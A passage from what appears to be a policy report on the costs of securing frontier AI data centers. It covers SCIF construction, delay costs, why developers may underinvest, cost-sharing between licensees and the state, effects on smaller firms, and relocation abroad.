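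| 15% of capital | $1.2 billion | 250 days | 33 cents |

The last column spreads the cost at Epoch's rate for servers.

A three-month delay costs $437 million in rent, slightly more than the 5 percent budget, but the owner earns some of that money later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW US data center over 12 years and found that a three-month delay reduces its value by $178 million. Doubling that for the example gives $356 million, slightly less than the 5 percent budget.

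The most important assumption is the value of an hour of computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a price of $10 an hour for Nvidia's GB200 and 70 percent use, which brings in nearly $200 million a month per 100 MW. Three months' revenue at the example facility would then be almost $1.2 billion, about as much as the 15 percent budget. Lost speed and slower research would also cost more at that rate. The regulator should therefore prefer expensive measures that let a facility open on time to cheap ones that delay it.

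The dollar cost also depends on what the percentage applies to. Five percent of the whole facility is $400 million, but 5 percent of everything except the computing equipment is about $120 million. The construction, staff and certification costs in the table come to well under 1 percent of capital with an inner zone, and about 2 percent if the whole hall meets SCIF standards. A total of 15 percent seems unlikely at SL4, though nobody can rule it out without prices for the equipment.

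### Building security in or adding it later

According to IAPS, building security features in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way. In the example, bringing the whole hall up to SCIF standards during construction costs $150 million. If the same work cost no more later but shut the hall for six months, the owner would also lose $874 million in rent, for a total of about $1.02 billion.

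Building it in is then cheaper on average if the chance of ever needing it is greater than 150 ÷ 1,024, or about 15 percent. But the $150 million is based on the price of offices, which don't have 40 large cooling pipes through their walls. If the true cost were three times as high, the threshold would rise to about 34 percent. Preparing the hall for conversion without completing it should cost less than either option and still shorten the shutdown.

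The building owner may not want to pay for a standard that only the current tenant needs. Holland & Knight advises landlords considering a SCIF to settle who pays, how long the tenant commits to stay, and whether the tenant must restore the space afterward. A regulator that requires a convertible hall should expect the owner to recover the cost through a longer lease or a higher rent.

### Why companies may spend too little

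The economic argument for requiring security has three premises:

1. A theft or an act of sabotage harms people other than the developer.
2. A developer pays for protection only when it expects to save at least as much as it spends.
3. Customers, courts and insurers don't make the developer pay for the harm to others.

If all three are true, developers will spend less on security than the public would want. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a measure costing $50 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent. The developer would turn it down because it would save them an average of only $20 million a year, although the average saving for the developer and everyone else combined would be $200 million a year.

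Nevo illustrates the first premise with the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in an AI system to use in wartime. The company's peacetime profits don't change, so it has little financial reason to look for the backdoor. But the size of the wider harm is uncertain. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that there is little precedent for a private AI company's security failure causing serious harm to society.

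Competition makes the second premise more plausible. A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't, even if all of them would prefer to be secure. A shared security requirement removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

The third premise is strongest for theft by a foreign state. The victims may never learn that a stolen model harmed them, and it would be hard to prove which developer lost it. A customer also can't easily see how well a developer protects its weights.

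Opponents reply that developers already have strong reasons to guard their most valuable asset. Mitch and colleagues note that several have published security frameworks and that many have the money and expertise to protect themselves. This argument is convincing for theft by criminals who would sell the weights to a competitor, because the developer would lose customers. It is weaker for theft by a state that secretly uses the model for hacking or weapons research, since the developer's sales might not change.

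Other industries show the same difference. Card companies lose money to fraud themselves, and they created a security standard without government orders. The electricity industry also began with voluntary standards, after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people. Some companies didn't fully follow them, although one weak utility could disrupt the whole grid. In 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, Congress made the standards enforceable. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regimes produced the best security, because too little performance data is public.

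Developers therefore probably have enough reason to reach SL3, which protects against criminals and insiders, without being required to. The case for requiring security is strongest at SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are states.

### Who could pay

The simplest rule is that the licensee pays, as nuclear operators do for their own guards and, through fees, for most of the regulator's work. Paying gives the company that designs the facility a reason to find cheaper ways to meet the standard. Whether the company can afford this depends on the price of computing. At Epoch's figures, the example facility costs about $1.5 billion a year to own and run, which leaves roughly $260 million of its rental income. A 5 percent security budget, or $96 million a year, would take more than a third of that.

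Licensees would try to pass the cost on to customers. Electric utilities can do this reliably. Days after the September 11 attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced it would let them recover prudent security spending through their rates. Unlike households, which can't easily choose another grid, AI customers can switch to a provider without the same costs. An extra 11 cents on a $2 price is therefore easier to pass on if every competing frontier facility needs a license.

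Taxpayers could help through grants, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against spending scarce public money on such a lucrative industry. They recommend faster reviews for projects that meet set criteria, such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. A government could add security to those criteria. In their model, opening three months earlier would be worth about $356 million to the example facility, enough to cover most of a 5 percent security budget at little public expense. This would work only if the government actually shortened the process, and it couldn't do so by skipping the security checks.

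Public money is easier to justify for research that every licensee can use. IAPS recommends funding work on chips that resist side-channel attacks. Nevo suggests that the government also license some of its anti-tamper technology to industry.

Nevo also proposes that the government follow its small pilots with full-scale SL5 facilities, after studying what they require and whether existing sites could be converted. The government would own the facilities and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

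At $40 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion would buy about 500 MW of ordinary AI computing without any extra security. Taxpayers would own chips that become outdated within several years, and officials would have to decide which developers could use them. Small pilots are a better first investment because the government would learn what SL5 costs before committing to pay for it.

Splitting the costs between the licensee and the state would fit the sample threat statement, which divides duties by the means of attack rather than by whether the attacker is an enemy state, as 10 CFR 50.13 does. The licensee would pay for everything up to SL4, including assessments and the cost of slower work. The state would pay for intelligence, government background checks, the most advanced mock attacks and SL5 pilots. If the state ordered a facility to move from SL4 to SL5, it would also pay part of the extra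 cost.

The state should pay for listed security measures rather than reimburse losses after a breach, because reimbursement would give every licensee a reason to blame a foreign government for its own mistakes.

### Effects on smaller firms

Security has fixed costs, so it is relatively cheaper for large facilities. If every licensed site needed a control room, testers and assessors that together cost $10 million a year, that would equal 0.1 percent of yearly rent at a one-gigawatt site, 0.6 percent at the example site and almost 6 percent at a 20-megawatt site. Some costs are higher for small firms even in dollars. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon estimated that a CMMC Level 1 self-assessment would cost a small company nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000.

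High security standards favor the largest firms, but a size threshold would exempt most small ones. The companies most at risk are mid-sized developers that hold powerful models but don't own a large cluster. They could rent space in a licensed facility and share its fixed costs, though this would make them more dependent on a few cloud providers. The regulator could reduce that dependence by requiring licensed providers to offer secure capacity to outside developers on published terms.

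The American Security Project argues that overlapping regulations are already concentrating the market, which creates single points of failure. It offers little evidence for this, but duplicate assessments would clearly hurt small companies most. This is another reason for the licensing regulator to accept evidence companies have produced for other regulators.

### Building abroad instead

The model from Phillips-Robins and colleagues allows a rough test of whether security costs would push construction abroad. A 100 MW US facility costs about $4 billion at the price used here, and its lifetime value in their model is roughly $10 billion.

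| Change at a 100 MW US facility | Cost |
|---|---|
| Security at 1% of capital | $40 million |
| Modest tariffs on servers | $43 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Security at 5% of capital | $200 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Security at 15% of capital | $600 million |

In the model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among ten countries. A 15 percent security cost might have about the same effect, while a 1 percent cost would have almost none. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that the general trends are more reliable than any single number. They also find that a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a facility's value, so customers willing to pay a little more for security could offset even a substantial cost.

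Moving abroad also brings security costs. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the model, but the ranking leaves out the war with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that war insurance there would cost 0.5 to 1 percent of capital a year, or $40 million to $80 million for the example. In their prolonged-war scenario, which adds a one-year delay and higher building costs, the Emirates fall to sixth place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

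A government can also make relocation less attractive by attaching the same security conditions to exports of advanced chips. Those conditions wouldn't apply to foreign developers that use chips from elsewhere, so strict rules could still give some of them an advantage. The size of that advantage would depend mostly on how much the rules slowed American research, which nobody has yet measured.
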